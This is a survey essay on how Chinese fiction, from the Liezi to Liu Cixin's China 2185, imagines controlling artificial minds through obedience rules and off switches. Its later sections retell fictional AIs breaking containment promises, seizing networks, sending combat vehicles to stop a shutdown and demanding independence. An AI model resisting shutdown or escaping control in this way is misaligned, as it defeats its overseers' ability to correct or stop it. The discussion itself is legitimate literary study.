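# How Chinese popular fiction imagines controlling artificial intelligence

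## The stories, their readers and the terms used

Chinese writers and film-makers have told stories about artificial people and intelligent machines for more than a century. Many of these stories are about control, which here means any way that characters try to make a machine do what they want, or to stop it. They may give the machine rules, fit it with an off switch, win its loyalty or bring it up well. The stories appear in magazines, books, film, television and web novels, which are long novels that authors publish online in short, frequent chapters, usually on a commercial platform.

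"Popular fiction" here includes all of these, including science stories for children. *Chinese Science Fiction* (Song, Isaacson and Li, 2024), a collection of scholarly essays, describes a genre meant for mass consumption but also for recognition by literary and scientific elites. The category is therefore loose, and can cover both a short story that critics admire and a commercial serial.

### Robot, electronic brain, artificial intelligence

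The Chinese word for a robot is *jiqiren*, literally "machine person". The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and the playwright Karel Čapek introduced it in his 1920 play *R.U.R.* In *The Myth of the "Subject"*, an essay on the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, Huang and Guo (2021) report the scholar Cheng Lin's argument that "machine worker" or "machine slave" would be a closer translation. *Jiqiren* loses the sense of forced labour, and readers may be readier to expect affection or resentment from a "machine person" than from a "machine slave", though this is a guess.

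The Chinese nickname for a computer, *diannao*, means "electronic brain", and older stories take it rather literally. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions* summarises a 2020 seminar at which the science-fiction scholar Wu Yan said that early stories did not clearly distinguish electronic brains, robots and artificial intelligence. Writers mostly portrayed all three as obedient servants with something to teach. Wu also found the term "artificial intelligence" in stories from before the reforms of the late 1970s. This is a little surprising, because Chinese critics under Soviet influence attacked the field as pseudo-science in the 1950s and 1960s, according to Bourne's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, though the term may have been more acceptable in fiction than in research.

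Asimov also blurred the line between robots and computers. Huang and Guo report that he thought of a robot as, in some respects, a mobile computer and of a computer as an immobile robot. The simplest usage is to call a machine with a body a "robot", keep "electronic brain" for the thinking computers of older stories, and use "artificial intelligence" for the mind itself, whatever houses it.

### Yan Shi's performer

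China's best-known early tale of a misbehaving machine is much older than these terms. It comes from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic traditionally credited to Lie Yukou, a philosopher of the fifth century BCE. But Sun (2025), in *Peculiar Devices*, a history of automata in Chinese texts, dates the book to the third century CE.

In A. C. Graham's translation, *The Book of Lieh-tzu*, King Mu of Zhou meets a craftsman named Yan Shi while travelling home from a tour of the west. Yan Shi comes to his audience the next day with a companion. When the king asks who the man is, Yan Shi replies that it is something he made and that it can do tricks. It sings in tune when he pushes its cheek and dances in time when he clasps its hand. The king takes it for a real man and calls his concubines to watch. Near the end of the show, it winks at the women and beckons to them.

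The king is furious and wants to execute Yan Shi. The terrified craftsman takes the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer, with a full set of artificial organs, muscles, bones, teeth and hair. The king then tests it himself and finds that it cannot speak without its heart, see without its liver or walk without its kidneys. Satisfied, he sighs and asks whether human skill can really achieve as much as the Creator. He has the figure loaded into a carriage and takes it home.

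The story already contains much of later robot fiction. A machine does something that nobody asked of it, its maker nearly dies for it, and an inspection of its insides appears to settle the matter. The inspection shows the king that the figure is not a man, but not why it winked or whether it will wink again. Nobody repairs it either, and once Yan Shi's parts are back together, the performer is just as it was before. Because the king had taken the figure for a man, he may simply have been angry at a stranger for flirting with his concubines, rather than at a machine.

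Retellings sometimes change who is responsible for the robot's destruction. In Bourne's short version, the angry and fearful king orders it. In Graham's translation, the king threatens the craftsman, who dismantles the robot to save his own life. This difference matters for any argument about who is responsible for a machine, and the translation is the better evidence. The threat had some basis in the classics. Sun quotes a passage from the Confucian *Book of Rites* that prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with strange devices, among other things.

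Early readers disagreed over what the performer implied about people. Zhang Zhan, who wrote a commentary on the *Liezi* in the fourth century, mentioned contemporaries who held that human intelligence comes from a mechanism. He rejected that reading of the tale and insisted that a spirit must control a thing. In his notes, Graham also mentions a suggestion that the story derives from a very similar Indian one that reached China in a Buddhist text. If so, the founding Chinese robot story is partly an import, which makes it weak evidence of a purely Chinese attitude to machines.

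Most of the other automata in Sun's history cause no trouble. A wooden monk of the Tang dynasty (618–907) begs for coins and calls out for alms when its bowl is full, and wooden figures from the same period pour wine and urge slow guests to finish their cups. Yan Shi's performer is the one modern writers return to. *Robot Narratives and Ethical Constructions in Chinese Online Science Fiction* (Bao and Chen, 2024) treats the performer's story as China's oldest robot narrative and points to a 2003 retelling by the science-fiction writer Lala.

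### A broken history

Science fiction arrived in China as a foreign genre in the last years of the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1911, and no continuous tradition links modern robot fiction to the *Liezi*. Many early translations of Jules Verne were made from Japanese versions. Song and colleagues tie the genre's rise to the shock of China's defeat by Japan in 1895, after which reformers decided that a modern nation needed modern novels. One of these reformers, the exile Liang Qichao, founded the journal *New Fiction* in 1902 and listed science fiction among its genres.

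Writers of that period often preferred improving humans to building machines. In Xu Nianci's "New Tales of Mr. Braggadocio", the narrator perfects an art of "brain electricity" that lets people communicate by telepathy and makes most modern technology unnecessary. In 1906 Lu Xun, later one of China's most celebrated authors, published a translation under the title "The Art of Creating Humanity". In the stories of made humans from these years, Bao and Chen see admiration for scientific enlightenment and little of the dread that such creatures aroused in Europe. That dread had appeared in China by the summer of 1933, when the newspaper *Jingbao* printed "The Future of Robots" and, four days later, "The Dangerous Robot".

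After the Communist victory in 1949, science fiction became a branch of children's literature, meant to teach science and support the government's plans for modernisation. It followed the example of Soviet writers. Song and colleagues add that the children's label gave authors some protection to try out ideas that would have been hard to voice in serious fiction. Robots and computers appear in titles such as Tong Enzheng's *Miracle of an Electric Brain* (1962) and Xiao Jianheng's *The Amazing Robotic Dog* (1965). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *China* entry cites the scholar Wu Dingbo's list of the period's common traits: the characters are mainly scientists, their patriotism and optimism resolve the conflict, and young readers can expect to live to see the story's events happen. Stories with these traits have little room for a machine that refuses an order.

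The Cultural Revolution silenced science fiction from 1966. The genre revived in 1976 and grew quickly after Deng Xiaoping told a national science conference in March 1978 that science and technology were productive forces. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts nearly a thousand titles between 1978 and 1983. New magazines opened, work by Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke appeared in Chinese, and authors began to write for adults. By Wu Yan's account, the public had seen robots as little more than obedient servants, but in this period began to worry about the moral codes that should govern them. Wei Yahua, among others, explored the problem of control, in a story about a man who decides to divorce his robot wife.

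Science fiction had been under criticism since 1979, when *China Youth Daily*, an influential state newspaper, ran opinion pieces on whether the genre was literature or science and on the faulty science in some of it. The criticism became political in October 1983, when a speech by Deng to the party's Central Committee launched the Campaign to Eliminate Spiritual Pollution. Its promoters denounced science fiction for spreading bourgeois ideology. The campaign peaked in mid-November and had faded by the spring of 1984, but its effects lasted much longer. Song and colleagues recount that many writers stopped or left the field, publication almost stopped, and the genre remained weak until the mid-1990s.

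One magazine, *Science Fiction World* in Chengdu, kept the genre going. It began in 1979 as *Science, Literature and Art*. It survived the loss of its state funding, and in 1986 it helped set up the Galaxy Award, the first prize for science fiction in the People's Republic. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, its readership peaked at 400,000 when the national university entrance examination set an essay on memory transfer, a stock science-fiction idea.

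From about 2000, writers could also reach readers through web platforms. Bao and Chen discuss more than a dozen web novels with robots in them, the earliest from 2002, and sort the robots into five types. Big-budget film followed in 2019 with *The Wandering Earth*, a box-office hit based on a work by Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*.

Song and colleagues argue that the dormant periods in this history lasted long enough that each new generation owed little to the one before it and started again from foreign models, first Japanese, then Soviet, then British and American. So when a recent web novel resembles a story from 1981, a shared foreign source is often a likelier explanation than influence from earlier Chinese fiction.

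### Readers and revenue

Chinese online literature had more than 33 million works and over half a billion readers by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's online literature grows in scale, expands global reach* (2026), which cites a report from the Chinese Writers Association. These figures cover every genre, from romance to martial arts. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the same date, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The share of these users who read online literature is uncertain, because the reader total may include some of the roughly 250 million readers the association counts abroad.

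Science fiction is a small but fast-growing part of Chinese online literature. The yearly industry report from the China Research Institute for Science Popularization measures novels by revenue, not by number of titles. *Interpreting the 2026 China Science Fiction Industry Report* (Chen and Yao, 2026) puts the 2025 revenue of science-fiction web novels at 3.48 billion yuan, more than double the 2024 figure. Xinhua's *China's online literature market maintains robust growth in 2025* (2026), citing a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences study, puts the whole market for reading online literature at 50.21 billion yuan. That would give science fiction about 7 per cent, though the figures come from two institutes that may define their categories differently.

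The science-fiction industry as a whole took 126.1 billion yuan in 2025, or about 18 billion US dollars by the conversion in *Chinese sci-fi eyes long-term growth after decade of fast expansion* (2026). It is tempting to quote that number as a measure of how much China loves these stories. Most of it has little to do with them:

| Sector, 2025 | Revenue (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Games (domestic market) | 77.91 |
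| Theme parks and tourism | 27.77 |
| Film and television | 8.16 |
| Merchandise | 7.07 |
| Reading, in print, digital and audio | 5.19 |

Reading accounts for about 4 per cent of the total. Chen and Yao count 39 science-fiction films in cinemas in 2025. Seven were Chinese, and they earned 1.04 billion yuan out of 8.14 billion, so Chinese audiences spent roughly seven times as much on foreign science-fiction films as on their own. These figures cover only one year, and another hit like *The Wandering Earth* would change the ratio, but people who watch Chinese stories about machines evidently watch many foreign ones too. Chen and Yao also list 15 online drama series, 64 animated series and 50 micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes.

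### The Three Laws and a disputed word

Chinese writers now commonly draw on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws below are translated back into English from the Chinese version that Huang and Guo give.

1. A robot may not harm a human, or by failing to act let a human come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless this breaks the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this breaks the First or Second Law.

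The order of the laws is important because it means a robot must sacrifice itself if told to, but must refuse an order to hurt a person. Asimov worked the laws out with his editor, John W. Campbell, who said the credit belonged to Asimov. The laws changed the fictional robot from a monster into an industrial product with a safety mechanism. Huang and Guo stress that they were never meant to be watertight, because the loopholes gave Asimov his plots. How the laws apply depends on what a robot understands by "harm" and "human". Asimov later added a Zeroth Law, which ranks above the others and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by inaction, let it come to harm. A robot that follows this law can find reasons to overrule any particular human.

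Chinese readers know Asimov's rules as the three *dinglü*, the word for a law in physics, as in Newton's laws of motion. English uses "law" for both gravity and the criminal code, but a Chinese translator has to choose between different words. Bao and Chen explain in a footnote that recent work on the translation favours *faze*, a rule, or *jielü*, a religious commandment, because Asimov's laws are not physical regularities. They credit Cheng Lin, whom Huang and Guo also cite on the word for robot, so both corrections rely heavily on one scholar's work. Bao and Chen also grant that *dinglü* has long been the standard term.

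*Dinglü* still has some merit as a translation. Engineers build the laws into the brains of Asimov's robots, and a robot that goes against them risks seizing up, so from the outside they can look very much like laws of nature. But Huang and Guo describe roboticists in Asimov's fiction who adjust the laws so that a robot is no longer fully bound by them, and robots that redefine the laws for themselves. Nobody can change a law of nature in these ways, so "rule" seems the better translation.

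The choice of term also affects who is blamed when a fictional robot does harm. If the rule is a law that is supposed to work like physics, a violation means that the manufacturer built the robot badly. If it is a commandment, the robot can understand it and still break it, so the guilt may lie with the robot itself or with the person who worded the commandment carelessly.

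## Robots bound by rules of obedience

The simplest way to control a machine is to build in a rule that it must do what people tell it, so that its owner doesn't have to persuade, reward or monitor it. The best-known version is Asimov's Second Law. In Chinese stories critical of this rule, the trouble tends to start while the robot is still obeying it. Robot stories from the 1960s and 1970s had less need for such a rule because their authors seldom accepted that a machine could refuse.

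### Machines that could not refuse

In Xiao Jianheng's story about a robot dog, a boy named Xiao Fan receives a toy dog, Kaman, as a birthday present from his uncle, a biophysicist. Kaman becomes attached to its owners and helps several lost children find their way home. When someone asks it to fetch a hat, it works out a shortcut after a single try. Xiao Fan wonders whether the dog is alive, so his uncle shows him the Animal Simulation Laboratory, where the animals have iron skin. The scientists explain that Kaman is a "logical machine" with a computer in its head, electronic eyes and microphones. It runs a preset program but can adjust its behaviour as it gains experience. Zhang (2024), in *Integrating Humans with Machines*, finds the story in a 1963 collection, so the 1965 date sometimes given for it is probably that of a later edition.

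The uncle credits Kaman's abilities to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its Chinese name had changed only a few years earlier. A Soviet dictionary published in Chinese in 1955 had called the field "brain mechanism theory" and attacked it. Two journal editors who wanted to publish a friendlier Soviet article consulted Gong Yuzhi, a Communist Party theorist, and settled on *kongzhi lun*, "theory of control". Zhang points out that the new name dropped the comparison between brains and machines, which was central to Wiener's theory, and made readers think of factory automation instead. The uncle makes the same connection when he tells Xiao Fan that cybernetics also lets a computer run a large factory.

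Kaman adjusts its own behaviour, but the uncle rules out the danger a reader today might see, that it could do so in a way nobody wants. He says that "machines are still machines" and that, however ingenious they become, they cannot match the bodies of humans and animals. Zhang traces this confidence partly to Marxist theory, which holds that thought grows out of labour and social relations, neither of which a computer has. Zhang also reads Mao Zedong's December 1963 comments on a report about Soviet debates over cybernetics as a denial that machines could think.

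Publishing the opposite view became risky. In "Siema", by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, a scientist builds a robot that becomes conscious, starts to observe him and finally tries to dissect him alive for its research on the nervous system. The Chinese magazine *Science Pictorial* serialised the story in 1963. Three years later, as the Cultural Revolution began, the magazine attacked its own decision to print it and called the idea that machines would dominate humans reactionary and anti-scientific. Editors could evidently publish a story about a rebellious robot in 1963, at least in translation, but not in 1966, so the obedient robots of these years are poor evidence of what their authors privately thought.

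Obedient robots could still make mistakes. In Liu Xingshi's "The Rural Doctor" (1963), a farming commune relies on a robot that examines patients and prescribes medicine by itself. It gets several complicated cases wrong, and the villagers complain. Nobody suspects the robot of ill will, but its medical knowledge is too limited. The remedy is to attach a television so that human doctors elsewhere can make the diagnosis from the robot's test results.

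Household robots appear in a more cheerful book, Ye Yonglie's *Little Smarty Visits the Future* (1978). Its hero, a boy reporter, falls asleep on a hovercraft that takes him to Futurecity, where he is to stay with the captain's family. In its summary, the publisher lists more than two dozen new technologies, including videophones, flying cars and artificial rice, and recommends the book for raising children's interest in science during the Four Modernizations, the government's development programme.

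One chapter is named after the family's robot, Iron Egg. According to Domino Theory's article *The Robotics of Liberation and Control*, Iron Egg does all the housework that people at the time would have expected women to do. The mother is a researcher. Virginia Conn, who studies Chinese science fiction at Stevens Institute of Technology, told the outlet that the book makes it very clear that the mother can do other things because she does not have to do the chores. Nathaniel Isaacson of North Carolina State University adds the political background, a promise that the socialist state would free people from household labour so that they could join the productive workforce. On this account, Iron Egg's obedience is taken for granted, and the focus is on what it allows the mother to do.

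### Lili, the robot wife

Less than three years after the story about Iron Egg, a robot that takes over a wife's chores, Wei Yahua wrote about a robot that serves as a man's wife. Wei was a journalist born in Xi'an in 1949. His first story about the robot wife appeared in the magazine *Beijing Wenxue* in January 1981, and the magazine *Yanhe* ran a sequel between May and July 1982.

In Wei's future China, most men have to marry robots. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wei Yahua* gives overpopulation as the reason. Hua Li, a scholar of Chinese literature at Montana State University, instead says in her interview with Domino Theory that parents' preference for sons has left too few women. The hero, an unnamed scientist, can choose among models and picks the "traditional Chinese model", a submissive robot called Lili.

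The rule behind Lili's behaviour comes from Asimov. Wei presented his story as a demonstration of flaws in the Three Laws, which he jokingly treated as an established doctrine of cybernetics in the bourgeois West. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* explains that Chinese science fiction still had to look like a lesson in real science. A satire on marriage could not easily pass as one without a technical fault in its plot. The joke also had a basis in Asimov's own *I, Robot* (1950), which includes "Runaround", a story about a robot whose directives conflict, as EBSCO's *I, Robot by Isaac Asimov* notes.

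Lili follows her husband's orders so exactly that she destroys his priceless research papers, though she doesn't intend to hurt him. None of the three laws prevents the loss. The First Law protects people, not papers. The Second Law requires her to carry out the order. The Third Law protects only the robot, and Lili is in no danger. Destroying a scientist's work arguably does harm him, and a robot with a broad enough idea of harm would have refused. But that robot would also weigh the husband's orders against its own view of his interests, which is not what he wanted when he chose the submissive model.

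A human assistant would probably have asked whether he meant it. Past a certain point, more obedience makes Lili worse at her job, because a robot that stopped to ask would be much more useful even if it was slightly less obedient.

In the sequel, the husband, presumably tired of an ignorant wife, orders Lili to educate herself. Her reading includes the history of feminism, and she then tells him that he is a chauvinist boor and demands a divorce. The plot is clever because she comes to rebel by following an instruction. A rule of obedience covers an order to study as well as an order to cook, but it gives no protection against what the machine may learn.

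Most of the sequel takes place in court, where the couple argue about Lili's "programming". According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, this programming owes more to China's newly revised Marriage Law than to anything in science fiction. Two provisions of that law are important to the plot. One gives husband and wife equal status in the home, and the other requires the court to grant a divorce when the couple's affection has completely gone and mediation has failed.

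The husband has made a home with Lili as his wife while giving her orders as if she were a machine, but under these provisions she cannot be both. If she is his wife, the law makes her his equal and he has no right to her obedience. If she is an appliance, he can demand obedience, but they were never married and she has no marriage to dissolve. Conn's reading also depends on Lili's legal status, since she becomes a subject in law only by appealing to a statute that binds human beings. For Conn, this makes the story a direct criticism of the legal framework for women, and of a supposedly equal society that treats some kinds of work, and some workers, as replaceable.

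The sequel also changes who the victim is. In the first story, the owner loses his papers because of the rule of obedience, and either the laws or his own careless orders could be at fault. In the sequel, the victim is Lili, and she objects to the rule itself. Her husband could not answer her complaint by wording his orders more carefully.

Accounts differ over who wants the divorce. In the Encyclopedia's summary of the sequel it is Lili, while Hua Li describes a husband who decides to leave his robot wife because she is too perfect and too obedient. Both may be right, since the husband may want to leave in the first story and Lili in the sequel. The two stories are harder to tell apart in English because Wu Dingbo edited, combined and translated them as "Conjugal Happiness in the Arms of Morpheus", which the American magazine *Amazing* published in September 1984.

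### A robot story or a marriage story?

Hua Li told Domino Theory that Wei was criticizing the preference for sons and the patriarchal image of the ideal wife, though she thinks the story also shows some unease about giving machines a place in the family. The Encyclopedia likewise treats Wei's robot women as allegories of relations between the sexes. If Lili simply stands for a human wife, her story is about husbands, and readers can learn little from it about controlling machines.

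The allegory does not explain everything, though. The courtroom scenes would need few changes if Lili were human, but the papers are ruined because she follows an order word for word without understanding its purpose. A resentful human wife could take an order literally on purpose, but Lili does it inadvertently. That part of the story is about a machine, and it would still work if she were a robot secretary.

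Critics in China took the stories as an attack on society and singled them out in a backlash against science fiction in 1982, a year before the official campaign against "spiritual pollution". They had some reason for suspicion, since some writers were openly using the genre to comment on the present. Wei Longfei, in an article on the science fiction of the later 1980s, quotes the novelist Zheng Wenguang's remark that science fiction reflects real life in a refracting mirror, where other fiction uses a flat one. Zhan (2014), in *The Transformation of Chinese Science Fiction in the Early 1980s*, thinks the genre gained humanist ideas by following the intellectual trends of the day, but lost some of its individuality and imagination. Lili is a better example of the humanist ideas than of the loss.

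The pairing of a man with an obliging female robot continued after the campaign. Wang (2025), in *Automated Care in a Domestic Space*, finds that Chinese portrayals of automated housework since the socialist period tend to match a male consumer with a female machine, and that the earlier ones tend to centre on a bachelor and his robot partner. Films have also used this pairing, though the robot sometimes refuses to obey. In the short film *Dr France* (2021), a scientist builds a copy of his former girlfriend, and the copy does not follow his orders.

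### How obedience goes wrong

Lili destroys the papers because her husband's order doesn't match his intention, and she can only follow it literally. He could give longer orders, with exceptions for valuable documents, but he would have to foresee each accident, and with that much foresight he would need little help from a robot.

In the animated short *Strength Test* (*Qiangdu ceshi*, 2020), a supervisor tells maintenance robots to check whether the handles in a carriage can bear the weight of one person. The robots send the passengers reeling and end up hanging all of them from the handles. Huang Mingfen (2024), in *A Multi-dimensional Inspection of Intelligent Robot Narratives in Chinese Science Fiction Movies*, describes this as a misunderstanding that comes from different knowledge rather than different needs. The robots want nothing for themselves, but they lack the experience that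 would lead a human worker to test the handles with a heavy sack in an empty carriage.

In the film, as in the accident with the papers, a machine does what somebody said, with terrible results. But the supervisor's order omits that the passengers matter, presumably because the supervisor never imagined having to say so. Literalness alone does not explain this omission, since a person's weight is a good way to test a handle. A working version of Asimov's First Law would supply the missing consideration. It would not have helped Lili's husband, though, unless she counted the loss of his papers as harm.

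Rules of obedience also tend not to specify whose orders count. Asimov's Second Law refers simply to human beings, so anyone present can give orders. Hua Li describes a story by Tang Fei in which an artificial intelligence runs an entire household and frees the wife from chores. The machine is obedient, but only the husband can configure it, so he alone controls it. Hua Li concludes that domestic technology will not necessarily change who holds power. Read alongside Iron Egg, the story shows that a woman can escape the housework and still have no say in how the house runs.

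The results are bloodier in the Hong Kong film *Gen-Y Cops* (2000). An American arms company ships a combat robot, RS-1, to Hong Kong for tests, and it opens fire on the people there. The robot is obeying its designer, whom the company has dismissed, but the shooting looks like a malfunction. He wants to steal the robot and sell it to an arms dealer.

Obedience can also harm the person being obeyed, and Lili's husband is the most likely example. He lives with someone who never contradicts him, and by the sequel his wife is calling him a boor. He asked for a submissive wife before he had ever lived with one, which weakens the case that the rule of obedience corrupted him. He may only have missed the arguments in which a human wife would have told him what was wrong with him. That is still a harm, and he seems to notice it eventually in Hua Li's version of the plot, where he leaves because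 Lili is too obedient.

In "The Rural Doctor", a gentler case, the villagers eventually call the robot "our doctor" instead of "that machine", and the narrator suspects that they would refuse to exchange it for a living doctor. Zhang notes that the human physicians now appear on a screen, cannot use a tongue depressor, and work through symptoms in the robot's if-then order. Zhang concludes that the human has become more mechanical without the machine becoming more human. This may be a little hard on the doctors, since the robot's procedure itself imitates medical reasoning, and following a checklist is not obviously a moral decline. But the people in the story do change to fit a machine that is supposed only to serve them, and its obedience does not prevent this.

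In another of Wei's stories, "A Curious Case" (1981), a robot physician named Fang Fang sees patients and performs complex operations without help from human doctors. Zhang reports the scholar Xiao Liu's argument that this independence is an illusion, because such a system depends on the programmers, engineers and physicians whose knowledge went into it. The point applies to Lili too, since she and her husband argue in court over a program that neither of them wrote.

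### Are the Three Laws a trap?

Bao and Chen suggest that rules like Asimov's have a deeper problem. Once robots have developed into intelligent beings, they write, a demand from the robots' "creators" to obey the Three Laws seems to lead into a kind of logical trap, and they add an idiom about spinning a cocoon around oneself. Bao and Chen hedge this claim with the word "seems", and they say the same of the opposite policy, in which people give up their human-centred view and try to judge the relationship from outside. So they are not recommending that anyone simply drop the rules.

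They do not spell out how the trap works, but the stories suggest two explanations. The practical one is that a rule against harm is useful only if the robot can recognise harm in situations the rule's author did not foresee. A robot with that much judgement can also judge the rule itself, and may conclude that it is mistaken or does not cover the case. A manufacturer can prevent this by making the robot simpler, but then the robot shreds research papers or hangs up passengers.

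This is a serious difficulty for an engineer, but it is not a contradiction. People understand laws and could reinterpret them to suit themselves, but they mostly obey them. Being able to get round a rule is not by itself a reason to do so. Kaman learns and adapts but shows no interest in disobeying, while Lili files for divorce after reading some history. Their authors chose these outcomes, so the difference is not evidence of which is more likely in a real machine.

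The moral objection to these rules is stronger. If robots are a form of intelligent life, it is hard to explain why they should remain servants for ever. Lili's case in court rests on this argument. It also underlies a much nastier episode in the web novel *Eternal World* (2022), where an artificial nanny named Li Yun takes up a butcher's knife because her employer will not accept her as human. Bao and Chen read the scene as an ironic comment on human behaviour. They argue more generally that when robots turn on people in these novels, much of the blame lies with human values and choices. But the moral objection applies only to machines with something like a mind, so it does not cover the maintenance robots in *Strength Test*.

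The best defense of rules is that these stories mostly test bad ones. Lili's rule has no provision for checking a destructive order, and the supervisor in *Strength Test* relies on a single sentence. Neither story shows that a better set of rules would fail. In "The Rural Doctor", the commune finds a workable fix during an afternoon's television installation by leaving the difficult cases to a human being. Fiction is also a biased sample. Huang Mingfen remarks that people generally expect robots to behave properly and keep to the Three Laws, but that a plot has to depart from what people expect. Stories therefore tend to leave out robots that follow their rules without trouble, so the number of failures in fiction is very weak evidence of how often rules fail.

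Bao and Chen's solution also needs rules. They want an ethical system for humans and robots living together, and they expect it to include codes of conduct and institutions. Unlike the Three Laws, it would restrain humans too. Wei's sequel had already used a rule of this kind. Lili answers the rule that she must obey her husband with a law that makes them equals and binds both of them equally.

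## Off switches and built-in self-destruction

Lili's husband had to argue with her in court, which an owner with an off switch would not need to do. A rule of obedience works only if the machine applies it sensibly, while an off switch works even if the machine misunderstands its orders. But somebody has to notice the danger, reach the switch and be willing to use it. Yan Shi did all this quickly when he took his performer apart in front of the king. Modern characters find it harder, partly because their machines object and partly because the characters have come to depend on them.

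### An official and his double

Huang Jianxin's *Dislocation* (*Cuowei*), shot in 1986, was the first Chinese film with a robot in an important role, according to Huang Mingfen. Its hero, the engineer Zhao Shuxin, had already appeared in Huang Jianxin's *The Black Cannon Incident*. Zhao now heads a bureau, and documents and meetings leave him no time for his own research. He builds a robot that looks like him and programs it to attend meetings in his place, according to the Melbourne International Film Festival's programme note. The robot's engineering is slightly clumsy. Helen Jones, discussing the film with a colleague in Lancaster University's *Robots on Film*, was amused by a scene in which the robot trails its charging cable behind it as it walks.

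According to Huang Mingfen, the double quickly picks up bureaucratic habits at the office. It even dares to hold back a document from the central authorities about reducing what Chinese calls "mountains of documents and seas of meetings", which puts Zhao on his guard. The double also intrudes on his private life, and Huang gives both as reasons why Zhao finally shuts it down.

According to Film Comment's *Kaiju Shakedown*, the android demands independence. Emperor Cinemas' *Dislocation (HKIFF48)*, a synopsis for a 2024 screening in Hong Kong, describes a power struggle between the engineer and his android. Zhao wins but loses his stand-in.

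Critics usually treat the film as a satire of bureaucracy. xirdalium's *dislocation* (2012), a blog post that draws on the *Encyclopedia of Chinese Film*, reads it this way. The director, Huang Jianxin, gives a similar account in the festival note, where he says he wanted to show how restrictive social conditions can distort a person's character. The episode with the document supports this reading. An order to hold fewer meetings threatens a robot whose only job is to attend them, much as it threatens a human bureaucrat. If Zhao had sent an ambitious deputy instead, the deputy might well have put the document in a drawer too.

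Lingxia Zhou, who recommended the film to Jones, also sees a fear of machines in it. Zhou points out that the robot double learns by observing people, and compares it with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to use abusive language. On this account, nobody programmed the double to be a bad official. Zhao's switch removes the double but doesn't change the bureau, so if he built another and sent it to the same meetings, he would probably get the same result.

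The satire explains why the double goes wrong, but the fear of machines better explains why Zhao reacts so strongly. A bad human deputy would only be a nuisance, but the double has Zhao's face and has started to move into his private life, so it might replace him altogether. Zhao also could not have switched off a human deputy.

### Two billion people and one switch

Zhao needs nobody's permission to shut down his own double. The decision is much harder in *China 2185*, an early novel that Liu Cixin finished in 1989, because the minds facing shutdown are legally citizens and end up inside the network that runs the country. No publisher has officially issued the novel, but it has circulated online since at least the early 2000s, according to Jessica Imbach's *Network Fantasies* (2024).

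*A translation of the prologue from "China 2185" by Liu Cixin* (2019) begins in Mao Zedong's mausoleum, where a young researcher bribes the old watchman with a bottle of Maotai liquor and sets up two scanners beside the crystal coffin. The scanners record Mao's brain molecule by molecule so that a computer can simulate how the molecules behave. The researcher's institute has already tried this with milk, and the simulated milk went sour after three days. He has also scanned five other dead brains. When the watchman asks what will happen if a computer receives a human brain, the researcher says he doesn't know and wants to find out.

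All six men wake up inside the computer. As copies of people, they are not artificial intelligence in the usual sense, but they present the government with the same problem because they are extremely complex software that nobody knows how to control.

As a first precaution, the government keeps the six on a single computer in a secret facility, cut off from the national network. In *A translation of chapter 8 from "China 2185" by Liu Cixin* (2019), this isolation fails about five minutes into an emergency People's Congress, which two billion citizens attend from home through 800 million terminals. A supercomputer under the Great Hall of the People condenses what they say into a few statements and shows the country's leader what percentage holds each view.

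At first the public is cautious. About a quarter of citizens argue that the six have a right to move around the network, just as other citizens can move around the country. But 73 per cent reply that industry, transport and national defence depend on the network, and that letting in such poorly understood software would be reckless. The leader is pleased. Then the public asks whether the six are attending the meeting. They aren't, because they would need a connection, and the leader admits that no law allows her to exclude them. The citizens demand a vote, and 51.4 per cent choose to let the six take part.

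The majority has become more generous by turning from security to fairness, though nobody has shown that the software is any safer than it was a few minutes earlier. The six may only send information to the central computer, but the barrier meant to keep them there is a polite request. A lieutenant flips the switch that connects their computer and types a message asking them not to enter the wider network. One of the six, an old man, tells him not to worry and says, "We won't go anywhere."

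The public does see part of the danger. Later in the same meeting, after the six have already been connected, 93 per cent agree that none of them should lead the country, because such a being could easily expand its power and would be hard to control.

Mao proves harmless. An ordinary old man, the second of the six, causes the disaster by copying himself into a multitude of digital people called "pulsars". They establish a Republic of Huaxia, named after an ancient word for China, to rescue traditional culture. They seize every connected system and bring the country to the brink of nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The leader stops them by shutting down the entire network. Before she can reach the switch, the pulsars send unmanned combat vehicles against the Great Hall to stop her, and young people on flying motorcycles have to rescue her. The shutdown also wrecks industrial systems and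 kills many people, because so much of the country runs on the network.

The pulsars think far faster than the people trying to stop them. By Imbach's figures, the two hours between learning of the shutdown and losing their connection feel to them like six hundred years. Chapter 8 presents the People's Congress as a political wonder because the government can convene one in thirty minutes, but the pulsars would live through 150 years in that time. They spend their last six hundred years working on a mathematical proof of the ethics of their national culture, which they hope will outlast them. A letter recording their history survives.

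Scholars disagree about what sort of society the leader destroys. Song (2015), in *After 1989*, describes a utopia that lasts 850 virtual years and calls the revolt a popular uprising with "democratic outcries", but also says the government has no choice but to shut the network down. Imbach describes a totalitarian state that forces every citizen to serve its mission and uses "mutation detection software" to find and eliminate anyone who deviates from the norm. Imbach has the better evidence, since this account comes from the letter, whose author is blunt about the persecution. But if Huaxia hunts its own dissidents, shutting the network down also kills them, so the choice still isn't easy.

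Liu finished the draft before the suppression of the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, so he did not draft the ending as a comment on it. Yu Xuying, in *Imagining Modernity in the 1980s*, argues that the war between the two republics stands for a conflict of ideologies, including modern nationalism and an older attachment to culture. Imbach also doubts that the novel is mainly about intelligent machines, and thinks Liu was more worried that China would stop developing. They are probably right about his purpose, but the chapter about the vote still works as a story about control, because any mind that could copy itself and break a promise would have been as dangerous, whatever the six men believe.

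After the crisis, the leader plans a new national network that, unlike the old one, will not be open to everyone. She has used the off switch once, with terrible consequences, and would rather keep dangerous minds out than use it again.

### Robots that decide for themselves

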